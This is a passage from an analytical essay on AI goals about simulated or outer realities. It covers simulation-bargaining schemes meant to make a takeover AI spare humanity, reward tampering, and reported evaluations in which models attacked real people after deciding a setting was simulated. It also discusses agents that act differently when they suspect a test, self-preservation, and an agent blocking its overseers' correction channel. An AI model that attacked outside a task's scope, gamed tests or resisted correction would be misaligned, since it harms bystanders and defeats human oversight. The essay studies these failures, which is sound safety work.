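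In his setup, an environment is a rule that takes the agent's actions so far and returns what the agent perceives next. The agent gives a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could generate. The exact probabilities don't matter, as long as some program can calculate a positive lower limit for each. For example, the nth environment on a list might have a probability of at least 1 in 2ⁿ.

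The utility function has to be "computably unbounded", meaning that a program can compute a lower bound on a history's utility from the beginning of that history, and that there is no limit to how large these bounds can be. De Blanc proves that the expected utility of any action is then either infinite or undefined. If there is also no limit to how low utility can go, expected utility is always undefined.

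To see how an average can fail like this, suppose that the probabilities of the environments are ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. If their utilities are 1, 2, 3 and so on, the expected utility is

½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2.

But if the utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, every environment contributes exactly 1, and the total grows forever.

The utilities must sometimes grow this fast because a short program can produce an enormous number, such as 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10. De Blanc considers the largest number produced by any of the first n programs on a list. As n increases, this record overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Otherwise, some program would calculate a number larger than the record for its own place on the list, which is a contradiction.

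For each record-setting program, he constructs an environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far and then delivers at least that much utility. Such an environment may be very improbable, but its probability can't shrink fast enough to offset the growth in utility. The reciprocal of the lower bound on that probability is a computable function, so the records exceed it infinitely often. Each time they do, probability times utility is at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge to a finite value. More experience doesn't help, because evidence that fits an environment perfectly never makes it less probable.

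De Blanc's utility function depends only on what the agent perceives. He admits that this may be his most questionable assumption, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families instead of the families themselves. His theorem therefore doesn't directly cover goals about unseen worlds, but the same construction works for them. Any program that generates the agent's observations can be extended to include an outer reality with an enormous number of paperclips. The added code can be short, and no observation can count against the outer reality, whereas an agent that expected to see that many paperclips tomorrow could find out that it was wrong.

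If the outer paperclips existed whatever the agent did, it could ignore them by comparing only the differences between its options. But for every size of reward, there is one hypothesis on which the makers give that reward for sparing the humans and another on which they give it for killing them. Suppose these hypotheses contribute +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on to the difference. The total is 0 if the terms are grouped as (1 − 1) + (1 − 1) + …, but 1 if they are grouped as 1 + (−1 + 1) + (−1 + 1) + …. Because the answer depends on the order in which the agent considers the possibilities, the claim that they cancel has no definite meaning.

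The obvious remedy is to put an upper limit on utility. Suppose n paperclips are worth n/(n + 1,000), so that 1,000 are worth 0.5, a million are worth about 0.999, and no number is worth more than 1. Expected utility is then always finite, but the agent hardly cares whether it makes a million paperclips or a trillion. Halving the weight of each successive layer can help with endless layers, but it wouldn't be enough, because a single outer reality could be any size.

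Philosophers who want to do as much good as possible face a related problem. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, borrows Ajeya Cotra's image of a train to crazy town, which carries passengers from plausible premises to increasingly strange conclusions. Some get off when a conclusion seems too weird, but Carlsmith suggests that in some places the track ends, because existing theories break down rather than just giving counterintuitive answers. An undefined expected utility is an example of such a breakdown.

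### How much each layer counts

Carlsmith also asks in passing whether people who care about the long-term future should count their effects on the level of reality simulating them. An all-layers goal gives those effects the same weight as any others, and an own-layer goal gives them none. Many goals between these two are also possible.

Soares thinks "are we in a simulation?" is the wrong kind of question. In a passage Matolcsi quotes, Soares supposes that many copies of him exist across a vast multiverse, some of them in simulations. He is then in a simulation to some degree, though he suspects the degree is small "compared to raw physics". An agent with this view would choose whatever is best across all the places where it is making the choice, weighting each place by how much of reality it makes up. The arithmetic is the same as before, with the weight of the simulated copies replacing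 the probability of being simulated.

To apply this, the agent needs a way to measure the weights. One commenter on Matolcsi's essay proposed using description length. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in the program that predicts the agent's observations halves the weight of the hypothesis. A program for the unsimulated case generates a universe and specifies the agent's place in it. A program for the simulated case generates a universe, then specifies a civilisation that runs simulations and one of those simulations. If the extra specification takes 20 bits, the simulated case gets about a millionth of the weight of the unsimulated case. An outermost-only agent would then give up a paperclip here only for more than a million paperclips outside the simulation.

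Matolcsi replied that the two descriptions should be about equally long. Finding an AI on Earth requires specifying a planet, a time and a place, while finding a simulated AI requires specifying the planet where the computer is, then a time and place in the simulation. If necessary, the simulation's makers could do without the computer and watch from space while life evolved on a real planet and built an AI.

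Soares initially agreed with the commenter. He thought the makers would have to choose among enormously many possible simulations, most of which would match no AI that ever existed, so each would get only a tiny share of the weight. While trying to draw up the terms of a bet with Matolcsi, he conceded that this argument was wrong, because the makers could, for instance, wait until real aliens nearby were about to build a dangerous AI and simulate that one. At least one reader still thought Soares had been right the first time.

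An agent could treat such weights as probabilities or as how much it cares about each world. If the outer reality leaves no trace, the agent would make the same choices under either interpretation.

In the same discussion, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni takes a simpler view and says he intrinsically cares only about the real world. He means as opposed to worlds that don't exist, so a simulation that somebody is actually running could still count. He is arguing against updateless decision theory, which tells an agent to follow the plan that would have looked best before it learned which world it was in. Such an agent acts partly for the sake of worlds it now knows are not real.

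Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory but no longer fully endorses it, finds DiGiovanni's position puzzling because someone who cared only about the real world would still sometimes want to bind their later self to a plan, even though the later self knows more about which world is real. In the usual example, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker stranded in the desert only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him from a cash machine in town. In the desert, the hitchhiker wants to be someone who will pay, but once at the machine, they would do better to keep the money. DiGiovanni replies that the earlier and later selves have different incentives, and he sees nothing strange in that.

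An agent that doubts its world is real is in a similar position. It may want to please possible simulators while it is unsure, then lose interest once it has good evidence that there are none. If it cares only about the real world in DiGiovanni's sense, it will then change its plans, whereas an updateless agent would stick to them.

### Ten real planets for one

The main proposal in Matolcsi's essay tries to exploit this uncertainty. He imagines that humanity builds a superintelligent AI that shares human values, and settles a large part of the universe. People then use a small fraction of their resources to simulate societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations only need to fool an AI that is barely capable enough to take over the world.

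After each simulated takeover, the operators check whether the AI leaves the humans alive and free on Earth, prevents anyone from building another dangerous AI, and rewrites its own code so that it will never harm the humans. If it does all this, they reveal themselves and give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or starts testing whether it is in a simulation before it has rewritten its code, they stop it, and at best it gets a server to run on. An AI that took over the real world might then spare real people, because it couldn't be sure that it wasn't in one of these simulations.

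The earliest version of the idea that Matolcsi knows of is a message Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 to SL4, an online forum. The idea later appeared briefly in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture".

To see which goals the reward would influence, suppose the AI gives up one planet's worth of paperclips in its own layer if it spares the humans, and its world keeps running whatever it decides. Let p be the probability that the AI is in one of these simulations, and assume there are no other simulations.

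- An own-layer agent loses one planet and gains nothing it cares about, so it always refuses.
- An all-layers agent loses one planet for certain and gains 10 with probability p. It accepts if 10p > 1, or p > 1/10.
- An outermost-only agent loses a planet it cares about only if its world is real. It accepts if 10p > 1 − p, or p > 1/11.

Matolcsi calculates as the outermost-only agent would. In his example, a paperclip maximizer sacrifices one planet if it is in base reality, which is less likely, and gains 10 if it isn't. The offer therefore works only if the AI already cares about a reality it has never seen. A maximizer that cares only about its own layer would still turn the Earth into paperclips, even if the operators promised it a thousand galaxies in their reality.

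A penalty for refusing, unlike a reward of real planets, can give an own-layer agent a reason to accept. Suppose the AI could eventually use a million planets in its own layer, and the operators stop it at once if it refuses but let its simulated universe run on if it accepts. Refusing gives an own-layer agent a million planets if its world is real and nothing if it isn't, while accepting gives it 999,999 in both cases. It should accept once p exceeds one in a million. But the operators would have to simulate a whole universe for it to fill. If they shut the simulation down whatever it chooses and reward it only with real planets, the own-layer agent again gains nothing by accepting.

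An AI that mostly wanted to survive would be easier to persuade. One more planet would do little for its survival, and it would have a strong reason not to risk being switched off.

Each AI should also become more confident that its world is real as it spreads through space, because simulators would have to simulate more and more of the universe. If p fell to 1%, an outermost-only agent would value the reward at 0.1 planets, against an expected loss of 0.99 planets, and would want to go back on the deal. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to rewrite its code early, while it still has doubts, so that an AI in base reality could not harm the humans even after working out that nobody would reward it.

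### How much humanity could pay

The value of p depends on how often humanity keeps control and how many simulations it runs afterwards. Suppose humanity keeps control in a fraction f of worlds like ours and runs n simulations in each, while an AI takes over in the rest. There are then fn/(1 − f) simulated takeovers for every real one. To persuade an outermost-only agent, humanity must run at least 10 simulations in each world it controls if f is 1%, and about 100 million if f is one in a billion.

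Soares suspects that f is far smaller still. He reasons from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly splits into branches. If a civilisation is badly enough prepared, saving it at the last moment might take more than 75 lucky quantum coin flips. The surviving branches would then be so rare that even by trading away everything they had, they couldn't get the others a single star. Matolcsi answers that there is no reason to measure the chance of survival from the present. Measured from 200 years ago, it could be much better, and people in the branches that have split off since then would be similar enough to us to make the same offer. Soares agrees that going back even 50 years would make a big difference, but points out that the survivors would then have many more lost civilisations to rescue.

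The AI researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI could also run simulations of young AIs after taking over, and let them do as they liked. Suppose humanity has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning and would run a million simulations if it did, for an average of 1,000 human-run simulations per world. The AI almost always wins, so it could make a young AI 99% sure that no human was watching by running about 100,000 simulations of its own. These could be short and crude, as long as they fooled the AIs inside them.

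Matolcsi replied that running simulations takes few resources compared with rewarding the AIs inside them. This is a good answer if the young AI has an outermost-only goal, because it then compares what it would gain from the human-run simulations with what it would lose in base reality. Bushnaq's simulations offer no reward and contain no paperclips that it cares about, so adding them changes neither the gain nor the loss. An AI running such simulations would have to offer real planets of its own to outbid the humans. Matolcsi doubts that it would, because some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, while an AI that values all planets equally would never give up more than it got back.

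Bushnaq also doubts that the number of simulations should matter at all. If Alice would almost certainly beat Bob in a fight over a pie, they might agree to give Bob a small slice, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. Bob doesn't deserve a bigger slice for promising to simulate Alice a million times. Soares similarly argues that the decision of an AI that cares about the outer world would depend on how much of reality it can turn into paperclips, not on how many copies of itself there are.

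Matolcsi agrees that, for a fixed total reward, the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that simply maximises expected paperclips. Suppose humanity and the AI are equally likely to win, and the winning humans are willing to give the AI 10 million planets. If they run a million simulations and give it 10 planets in each, the odds that it is being simulated are a million to one, and the odds multiplied by the reward are 10 million. If they run one simulation and give it all 10 million planets there, the odds are even and the product is the same. He prefers the first plan only because a real AI might not be an ideal maximizer, and a high probability of being simulated might influence it more than a large reward.

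The AI must also believe that somebody would keep the promise. Wei Dai doubts that anyone alive today can bind their distant future self to it. A child might vow to spend a future fortune on comic books, but the adult would ignore the vow. Matolcsi thinks that people might keep a small enough promise. Another commenter suggested that a young AI wouldn't know whether people would keep the promise, and would put the chance at one half. The 10 planets are then worth five in expectation, so the thresholds rise from 1/10 to 1/5 for the all-layers agent and from 1/11 to 1/6 for the outermost-only agent.

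The AI might also lose much more than a planet by sparing the humans, because the fastest way to start spreading through space could be to turn the whole Earth into a factory. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that every year of delay puts another three galaxies permanently out of reach, and 10 planets are negligible by comparison. He proposes that the operators find out how much each AI expects to lose and offer it considerably more. He thinks a year's delay would sacrifice at most a hundred-millionth of the reachable universe, even with rival aliens expanding nearby, and he believes enough people would be willing to give that up.

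Soares still thinks the simulations are an unnecessary complication. A friendly civilisation that came across an AI in its own universe wouldn't need to stay hidden while testing it. It could offer the AI a star for a stored copy of the people the AI had killed. AIs that expected such offers would have a reason to keep copies, although Soares warns that some buyers might want them for their own purposes. An own-layer maximizer could accept this deal, because the star would be in its own layer.

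## How training could produce such goals

The paperclip maximizers discussed so far had their goals by assumption. Modern AI systems acquire whatever goals they have through training, in which developers score what a model does and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One commenter on the short story doubted that training could make an agent care more about an outer reality than about its own feedback.

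### The argument from feedback

The commenter's doubt rests on an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Training changes a model only through feedback on its behaviour.
2. Feedback depends on what the trainers or their instruments can register.
3. They can register nothing that happens in an outer reality they don't perceive.
4. Caring about such a reality therefore never earns a model a higher score.
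5. Training will therefore not produce models that care about one.

The argument is about what the trainers perceive, which may be more than the agent perceives. Trainers who run the agent's simulation are in its outer reality and can reward the agent for its effects there. For example, they could give a game-playing program a point whenever its moves switched on a lamp in the laboratory, and the program would learn to switch on the lamp without ever perceiving it. The argument is strongest for realities that neither the agent nor its trainers can perceive.

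Training could still produce a concern for an outer reality that feedback can't reward, because feedback can't penalise that concern either, as long as the agent behaves the same in training with or without it. Suppose that in every training task, the action that makes the most paperclips in the agent's own layer has no effect on any other layer. An own-layer agent and an all-layers agent then choose the same actions and get the same scores. So does an outermost-only agent, as long as it gives its own layer some chance of being the outermost. Since the scores don't distinguish these agents, which one training produces depends on how the model started out and which goals its design makes easiest to learn, which researchers call its inductive biases.

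Feedback does matter when acting on the concern lowers the agent's score. In an earlier example, action A made 10 paperclips here, while action B made 8 and had a 0.3 chance of making another 10 outside. The all-layers agent chose B. Its trainers would count only 8 paperclips, so training would push it towards A. But several different changes could lead it to choose A, and all would earn the same 10 points. It might stop caring about the outside, or value an outer paperclip at less than two thirds of a local one. It might lower the probability of the outer paperclips to below 0.2 while caring about them just as much. Or it might learn to choose A whenever somebody is counting its paperclips.

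The argument therefore shows that training will discourage an agent from losing points for the sake of an outer reality, but it doesn't rule out a concern that lost no points during training. The commenter's claim was about caring *more* about the outside, and it is better supported, since an agent that regularly sacrificed local results would lose points. The exception is an agent that cares only about the outermost reality and believes it is already there. It loses no points for this, but its behaviour could change a great deal if it stopped believing it was in base reality.

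Still, a model could have many concerns that training doesn't penalize, such as a concern for the happiness of ghosts. Something has to make a concern for outer realities more likely than the others.

### A concept that reaches beyond its training

The model might learn to pursue paperclips in general, with a concept of a paperclip that also covers those in other layers. Researchers have seen goals extend in ways nobody chose. In one experiment, they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem and then made it choose between a yellow star and a red gem. It almost always went for the star, although its training had never favoured colour over shape. Another agent, which had learned to collect keys, sometimes spent the rest of the game trying to get the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already had.

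A model that wants paperclips might treat an outer reality in the same way. If it learned that more paperclips are better, and nothing taught it to count only those in its own layer, it would also value paperclips in any other layers it added to its world-model. De Blanc's translation method, however, turned a goal about "the universe" into a goal about the agent's own layer. A neural network might do either, and its training scores would not show which.

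This route leads more naturally to an all-layers goal than to an outermost-only one. To acquire an outermost-only goal, the model would also have to become indifferent to the paperclips in front of it if they turned out to be simulated, even though it was rewarded for those paperclips.

One reader of the gem experiment asked whether the agent would go by shape if its training included other objects with the same colour but different shapes. Trainers could similarly give an agent tasks in which making local paperclips and making outer paperclips require different actions, and reward it only for the local paperclips. But they can build such tasks only with layers they control, and would have to hope that the agent's preference for local paperclips carried over to layers outside their own world.

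### Whoever controls the reward

An agent trained with rewards might come to want the reward itself. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) analyse an idealised agent that must learn its goal from what it observes. Suppose we send it a large reward whenever something about the world satisfies us, and leave it to work out what that is. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward satisfied us, and no observation can prove it wrong.

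A robot's owner presses a button to give it a point whenever the house plants look healthy. The robot might think that points come from healthy plants, from presses of the button or from a number changing in its memory. These always occur together during training. If the robot later presses the button itself while the plants are dying, it still gets the point. A robot that cared about the plants could decide not to count that point, but nothing it observes shows that it should. Cohen and colleagues conclude that such an agent has an incentive to interfere with how it gets its reward.

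*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) had already described several forms of this interference. In a typical system, a program converts information about the state of the world into a number, and an agent whose goal is a high number may have reason to rewrite the program or change its output. In 1954, experimenters did something similar to a rat by putting an electrode into the pleasure centre of its brain, which increased its "reward" directly.

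If the robot's whole world is a simulation, the program that calculates its points may be running on its makers' computer. The robot could then also hypothesize that its points come from whoever runs the simulation. As long as nobody outside interferes, this hypothesis predicts the same points as the others, so training can't rule it out. A robot that took it seriously would have a reason to find out what those people want, or to get control of their computer.

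Whether this amounts to caring about an outer reality depends on what the robot takes its reward to be. If it only wants the number in its memory to go up, it cares about its makers and their world only as a means to raise that number and keep it safe. But if it wants the approval of whoever is ultimately in charge, its goal may be about people in an outer reality. Both versions would have earned the same points in training.

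The same reasoning applies to people in our own world who have no part in the training. A rival company or a future owner of the model might promise to reward it later for something it does today, which we can call a distant incentive. Suppose the developers give a model 1 point for doing a task as asked, and the model sees a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone else will later give it 5,000 points for doing the task differently. The distant offer is worth 5 points in expectation, so a model that wanted only to maximize its points would accept it. The makers of a simulation could make such an offer too. Matolcsi's promise of 10 real planets for sparing humanity is a distant incentive, although it is aimed at an AI that wants planets rather than points.

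Training gives some protection because it counts only the points that developers assign. A model that gave up those points for distant offers would score badly and learn to ignore them. But if no such offer came up in training, the model has had no chance to learn this, and its response to the first one is hard to predict.

### Learning the concern from people

People are a counterexample to the argument from feedback. Natural selection depends only on the survival of descendants in this world, yet some people say they care a little about a base reality outside it.

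A language model could pick up a concern for outer realities from people who have it. The model is first trained to predict the next word in human-written texts, including some about the simulation hypothesis. To predict what someone who believes the hypothesis will write about base reality, it needs some representation of what that person cares about. The training feedback therefore depends on sentences about an outer reality, though it can't depend on the outer reality itself.

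A model can predict a concern without having it, since it also has to predict people who believe the Earth is flat. Later training teaches the model to answer as a fairly consistent character, which developers score mainly for being helpful and harmless. They have little reason to score its attitude to base reality, so whatever attitude it absorbed from human writing might survive.

A goal learned by imitating people who care about base reality would probably be weak, since the model would presumably discuss the subject and then, like them, return to its ordinary work. Writing about AIs may be a worse influence. The narrator of the short story reorganises its whole life around the possibility of an outer world, and a model that learned from stories how an AI should behave could learn to do the same. This is speculation, and a model might equally learn from the objections in the comments.

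### Teaching it on purpose

Developers might also want an AI to believe in an outer reality. In *A testable framework for AI alignment*, Habdank (2026) proposes Simulation Theology, a worldview for AI systems in which our universe is a simulation run by a "Higher-Level Optimizer". In this worldview, the optimizer uses human lives to train a combined model of human intelligence for work in base reality. Habdank compares this to engineers training thousands of virtual robots at once and then loading the result into a physical one.

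The optimizer sees everything, can nudge events or override the laws of physics, and will shut down the simulation if the simulation stops being useful. Human lives are useful to the optimizer only if they are free and varied. An AI that killed people, enslaved them or made all their lives alike would therefore risk its own existence.

The idea comes from research on people with psychopathic traits. Habdank cites evidence that they behave better if they believe in a God who sees everything and will punish them. The effect differs between groups, and Habdank advises caution in extending it to machines.

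The paper reports no experiments but sets out a four-phase plan. Researchers would first fine-tune an existing model, such as Llama, on scenarios based on the worldview of Simulation Theology and measure the model's honesty. They would then look for the worldview's concepts inside the model, add them to the written principles that some developers train their models to follow, and finally include the worldview in a model's initial training. The hypothesis is that models that have internalised Simulation Theology deceive people less than models trained by the usual methods, which could be true whether or not we live in a simulation.

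Even if the plan worked, the AI wouldn't have to care about the outer reality. It would behave well to avoid termination, and a goal about its own layer is enough to motivate that, as the off-switch example showed. Habdank gives the AI no prospect of reaching base reality, so that it has nothing to gain by taking humanity's place. Developers would teach the AI a belief about the outer reality and rely on the desire for self-preservation that the paper expects any goal-directed AI to have.

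The belief may be unstable. The AI has to be confident that humans are the purpose of the simulation, but also accept that it can't know what the optimizer is optimising for, which is meant to stop it from looking for a loophole. An AI that took the second point seriously might doubt the first. Habdank concedes that a superintelligent AI could reject the whole worldview in favour of something simpler, or pretend to believe it. The first phase of the plan includes looking for mentions of the optimizer in the model's reasoning, but a model that was pretending would mention it too.

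A model taught to see its world as a simulation may also take the people in it less seriously. Simulation Theology tries to prevent this by making those people the purpose of the simulation. Recent models have not been taught this, and some have treated "it's only a simulation" as permission to do what they otherwise shouldn't.

### When models decide that a setting is unreal

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model tried to attack a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined the incident for the Institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

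The researchers wanted to know whether Mythos 5 attacked because it believed the developer was simulated. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. They took the summary from just before a key step of the attack, removed misleading words such as "persona" and "sim", and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was a real person and the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue, with another program generating fake results for its actions, or asked it directly about the developer.

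With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack would be harmful and outside the scope of the exercise. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in the main comparison frequently attacked under conditions where, when asked, they said attacking would harm real people.

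Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking that the developer was simulated. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers have, and clocks that showed 2026, which was the correct year. It also argued that responsible designers would never make it attack a stranger, so the developer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the designers intended the attack. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. They call this a form of motivated reasoning, probably driven by a tendency to complete tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect.

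If they are right, the model's belief about whether its setting was real depended partly on what it was already trying to do. So we can't treat that belief as fixed and infer from the attack what the model cares about.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises to see how often they would try to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, and the other four models in 1% or fewer. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

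*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), an earlier report on the same evaluation, concludes that Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it noticed the simulation. In the 10 scenarios where Astra had most often broken the rules, adding one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope reduced its attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. The sentence did not make the simulation more convincing, so Astra's behaviour also depended heavily on what it thought the rules were.

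Suspecting an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves well, seems to have the opposite effect. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of its runs, while newer Anthropic models considered it much more often and rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or only better at recognising a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which measures how well models detect tests, notes that a model may behave well because somebody is testing it, or badly because it thinks that actions in a simulation have no consequences.

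Studies that deliberately change how a task is described also give mixed results. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave one small model 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they presented the situation as real or hypothetical. The model flatly refused 16.5% of the "real" prompts and 10.7% of the "hypothetical" ones. But it complied with about 11% of each, and most of the gap in refusals was made up by ambiguous answers to the "hypothetical" prompts.

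The researchers also gave 200 harmful requests to 35 models. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real, and 13.2% when it said that a grader would assess the response. Individual models varied widely, and only 21 of the 140 measured effects were statistically significant. Both additions to the prompt made models more careful on average, so neither a belief that the setting was real nor a belief that it was a test can explain their caution by itself.

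*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation reduced the bias in almost all of them. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when Anthropic altered the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 so that it was less likely to mention being tested, the model in some cases became more likely to misbehave. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found smaller effects. In one, by Knecht and colleagues, models' remarks about being tested had only a limited effect on what they did. The other compared how often models comply when they think they are being observed and when they don't, and found a difference of more than 1% in only 5 of 25 models.

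A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it without acting differently. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate things to measure. Counting how often models say "this is a test" measures only the second.

### Telling concern for an outer reality from sensitivity to tests

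These experiments show that some models behave differently when they suspect a test or a simulation. They don't show that any model cares about an outer reality, because the suspicions are about the world we share with the models. When Mythos 5 called the developer simulated, it was claiming that the people who designed the exercise had created a fake account. Those people, the graders and the computers that run the model are all part of our world. The clues that make models suspicious are often about human habits too. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that the models it examined became suspicious because a task was implausible, not because the scenario was unrealistic.

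The behaviour also has simpler explanations. A tendency to finish tasks would explain the attacks, and a tendency to do what graders like would explain the restraint. A model might also hold that harming simulated people doesn't matter, as most people do about shooting somebody in a video game. That would be a view about which layers count, but only about layers inside our world.

The runs in which another program invented everything the model saw are a harder case, because the model really was in a simulation and our world was its outer reality. But it had already learned about our world from human writing, so it was in much the same position as Chalmers's newly simulated visitor to Las Vegas. If such a model cared about real people, it would care about a world it had learned about before the simulation began.

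To detect concern for an outer reality, researchers would have to vary whether anybody will see or score a choice separately from whether that choice affects a world the agent won't observe. They could start with a simple agent in a world they built. The agent collects paperclips on a grid, and a window sometimes shows it a second grid outside, where its actions can also make paperclips. A gauge shows the chance that an action will work outside, and the agent can learn from the window that the gauge is accurate. The trainers score only paperclips on the first grid, and during training the actions that make the most paperclips on one grid also make the most on the other.

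The researchers then close the window for good, stop all scoring, and offer the earlier choice between 10 paperclips here and 8 here with a chance of 10 more outside. As the gauge rises from 0 to 0.5, an all-layers agent should switch to the second option when the reading passes 0.2, while an own-layer agent should never switch. An agent that is only sensitive to tests should respond to whether somebody is scoring it, whatever the gauge shows. The researchers could also announce that the gauge had been reading too high, to find out whether the agent recalculates or follows a fixed table of scores. Because the gauge sets the probability, they could measure how much the agent values the outer paperclips. If the outside had never left a trace, the agent's choices alone would not reveal this.

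A language model would be harder to test in this way. It might not believe what the researchers told it about the outside, or it might guess the purpose of the experiment and choose whatever it thought they wanted. Asking it what it cares about would not be enough, since Mythos 5 attacked people it said it would be wrong to harm. The researchers would have to give it choices that require it to give up something it values, and track what it suspected. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, usefully separates agents that suspect an evaluation from those that only treat their environment as simulated. Agents in the second group mostly do so because they notice that the clock moves forward whenever they use a tool. Comparing choices within each group would help to separate the two effects.

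In all these experiments, the outer reality would be our world or something we had built inside it. Researchers could change only what the model believes about a reality outside our own.

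## Limiting the goal to the outermost reality the agent can perceive

A goal about every layer, or about whichever layer is in fact outermost, may concern places the agent can never reach. A goal about the outermost layer the agent can perceive, which the commenter on the short story thought might be sane, leaves out any reality the agent can't perceive or influence, so it seems to avoid most of the trouble with untestable rewards. But which reality counts then depends on the agent's actions, and this has some odd results.

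### Writing the goal as a formula

Number the layers outwards, so that layer 0 is the agent's own, layer 1 contains the simulation of layer 0, and so on. Let V(j) be the number of paperclips in layer j when we judge the agent, at time T. Let k(t) be the outermost layer within the agent's reach at time t. The agent's utility is then

U = V(k(T)).

If the agent never finds an outer reality, k(T) is 0 and its own paperclips count. If it escapes into its makers' world, k(T) is 1 and the paperclips it left in the simulation count for nothing.

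"Within reach" could mean that the agent perceives a layer or that it influences one. The program that learned to switch on a laboratory lamp influenced the laboratory without perceiving it. An agent might also perceive a layer it can't influence. Suppose a screen shows it a warehouse in the makers' world containing 5,000 paperclips, and nothing the agent does can change that number. If perception is enough, the agent scores 5,000 whatever it does and has no reason to prefer one action over another. If influence is required, it keeps making paperclips in its own layer.

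Influence has to be defined narrowly, though, because every simulated agent affects its makers' world a little. Its actions change what their computer does, and so how much power the computer uses. If the makers are themselves in a simulation, that change in power use alters a calculation one layer further out, and so on. If any influence counts, every layer is within reach, and this goal becomes the same as the outermost-only goal. A designer would have to require influence that the agent can predict and direct. From here on, a layer is within reach if the agent can both perceive it and influence it in that stronger sense.

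The commenter's reservation is that the goal doesn't specify how to divide effort between making, preparing and searching. This is partly the ordinary difficulty of planning, since given a formula and a prior, every plan has an expected score, even if nobody can calculate it. But the commenter's wording also leaves out *when* to check which reality is outermost. The formula above is based on a single check at the end, and other choices of timing lead to different plans.

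### An agent that prefers not to look

Suppose the agent can make 100 paperclips in its own layer. There is a 10% chance that an outer reality exists, and a search that uses no resources would find it. The outer reality has no paperclips yet, and the agent could make only 5 there. Finding it wouldn't stop the agent from making the 100 in its own layer.

An own-layer agent gets 100 whether or not it searches. An all-layers agent expects 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 100.5 if it searches and 100 if it doesn't. An outermost-only agent counts its own paperclips only if there is nothing outside, so it expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5 if it searches and 90 if it doesn't. None of these agents has a reason to avoid the search.

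The outermost-perceivable agent also expects 90.5 from searching. But if it doesn't search, its own layer remains the outermost one it can perceive and it is certain to get 100, so it prefers not to search.

Now suppose the agent could make 1,000 paperclips outside, but the search would use up material for 40 paperclips at home. The table gives the expected scores in both cases.

| Goal | Free search, 5 outside: search | Free search, 5 outside: no search | Search costs 40, 1,000 outside: search | Search costs 40, 1,000 outside: no search |
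|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own-layer | 100 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| All-layers | 100.5 | 100 | 160 | 100 |
| Outermost-only | 90.5 | 90 | 154 | 90 |
| Outermost-perceivable | 90.5 | 100 | 154 | 100 |

In the second case the outermost-perceivable agent searches, as the all-layers and outermost-only agents do, but its threshold for searching is higher. If searching uses up 40 paperclips, the outermost-only agent searches if it could make more than 360 outside, the all-layers agent if it could make more than 400, and the outermost-perceivable agent only if it could make more than 460. If searching uses none, the outermost-perceivable agent searches only if it could make more than 100 outside, however likely the outer reality is.

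The agent would also give up paperclips to stay ignorant. Suppose the makers, if they exist, are going to announce themselves, and only 5 paperclips are possible in their world. Letting the announcement through has an expected value of 90.5, so the agent would give up to 9 paperclips to block it. People testing an AI in a simulation might like it to have no interest in getting out, but this agent would also try to block the channel they would use to correct it.

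None of this breaks the axioms of rational choice, because the formula gives every outcome a number, and each outcome includes whether the agent found the outer reality. Free information can't normally hurt an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can ignore whatever it learns. Here it can hurt, because finding an outer reality changes which reality determines the agent's utility, even if the agent doesn't act on the discovery.

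### Discovery as a switch

The same problem arises with off switches. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines an AI with explosives attached and a person ready to set them off if it misbehaves. The AI then has a reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person.

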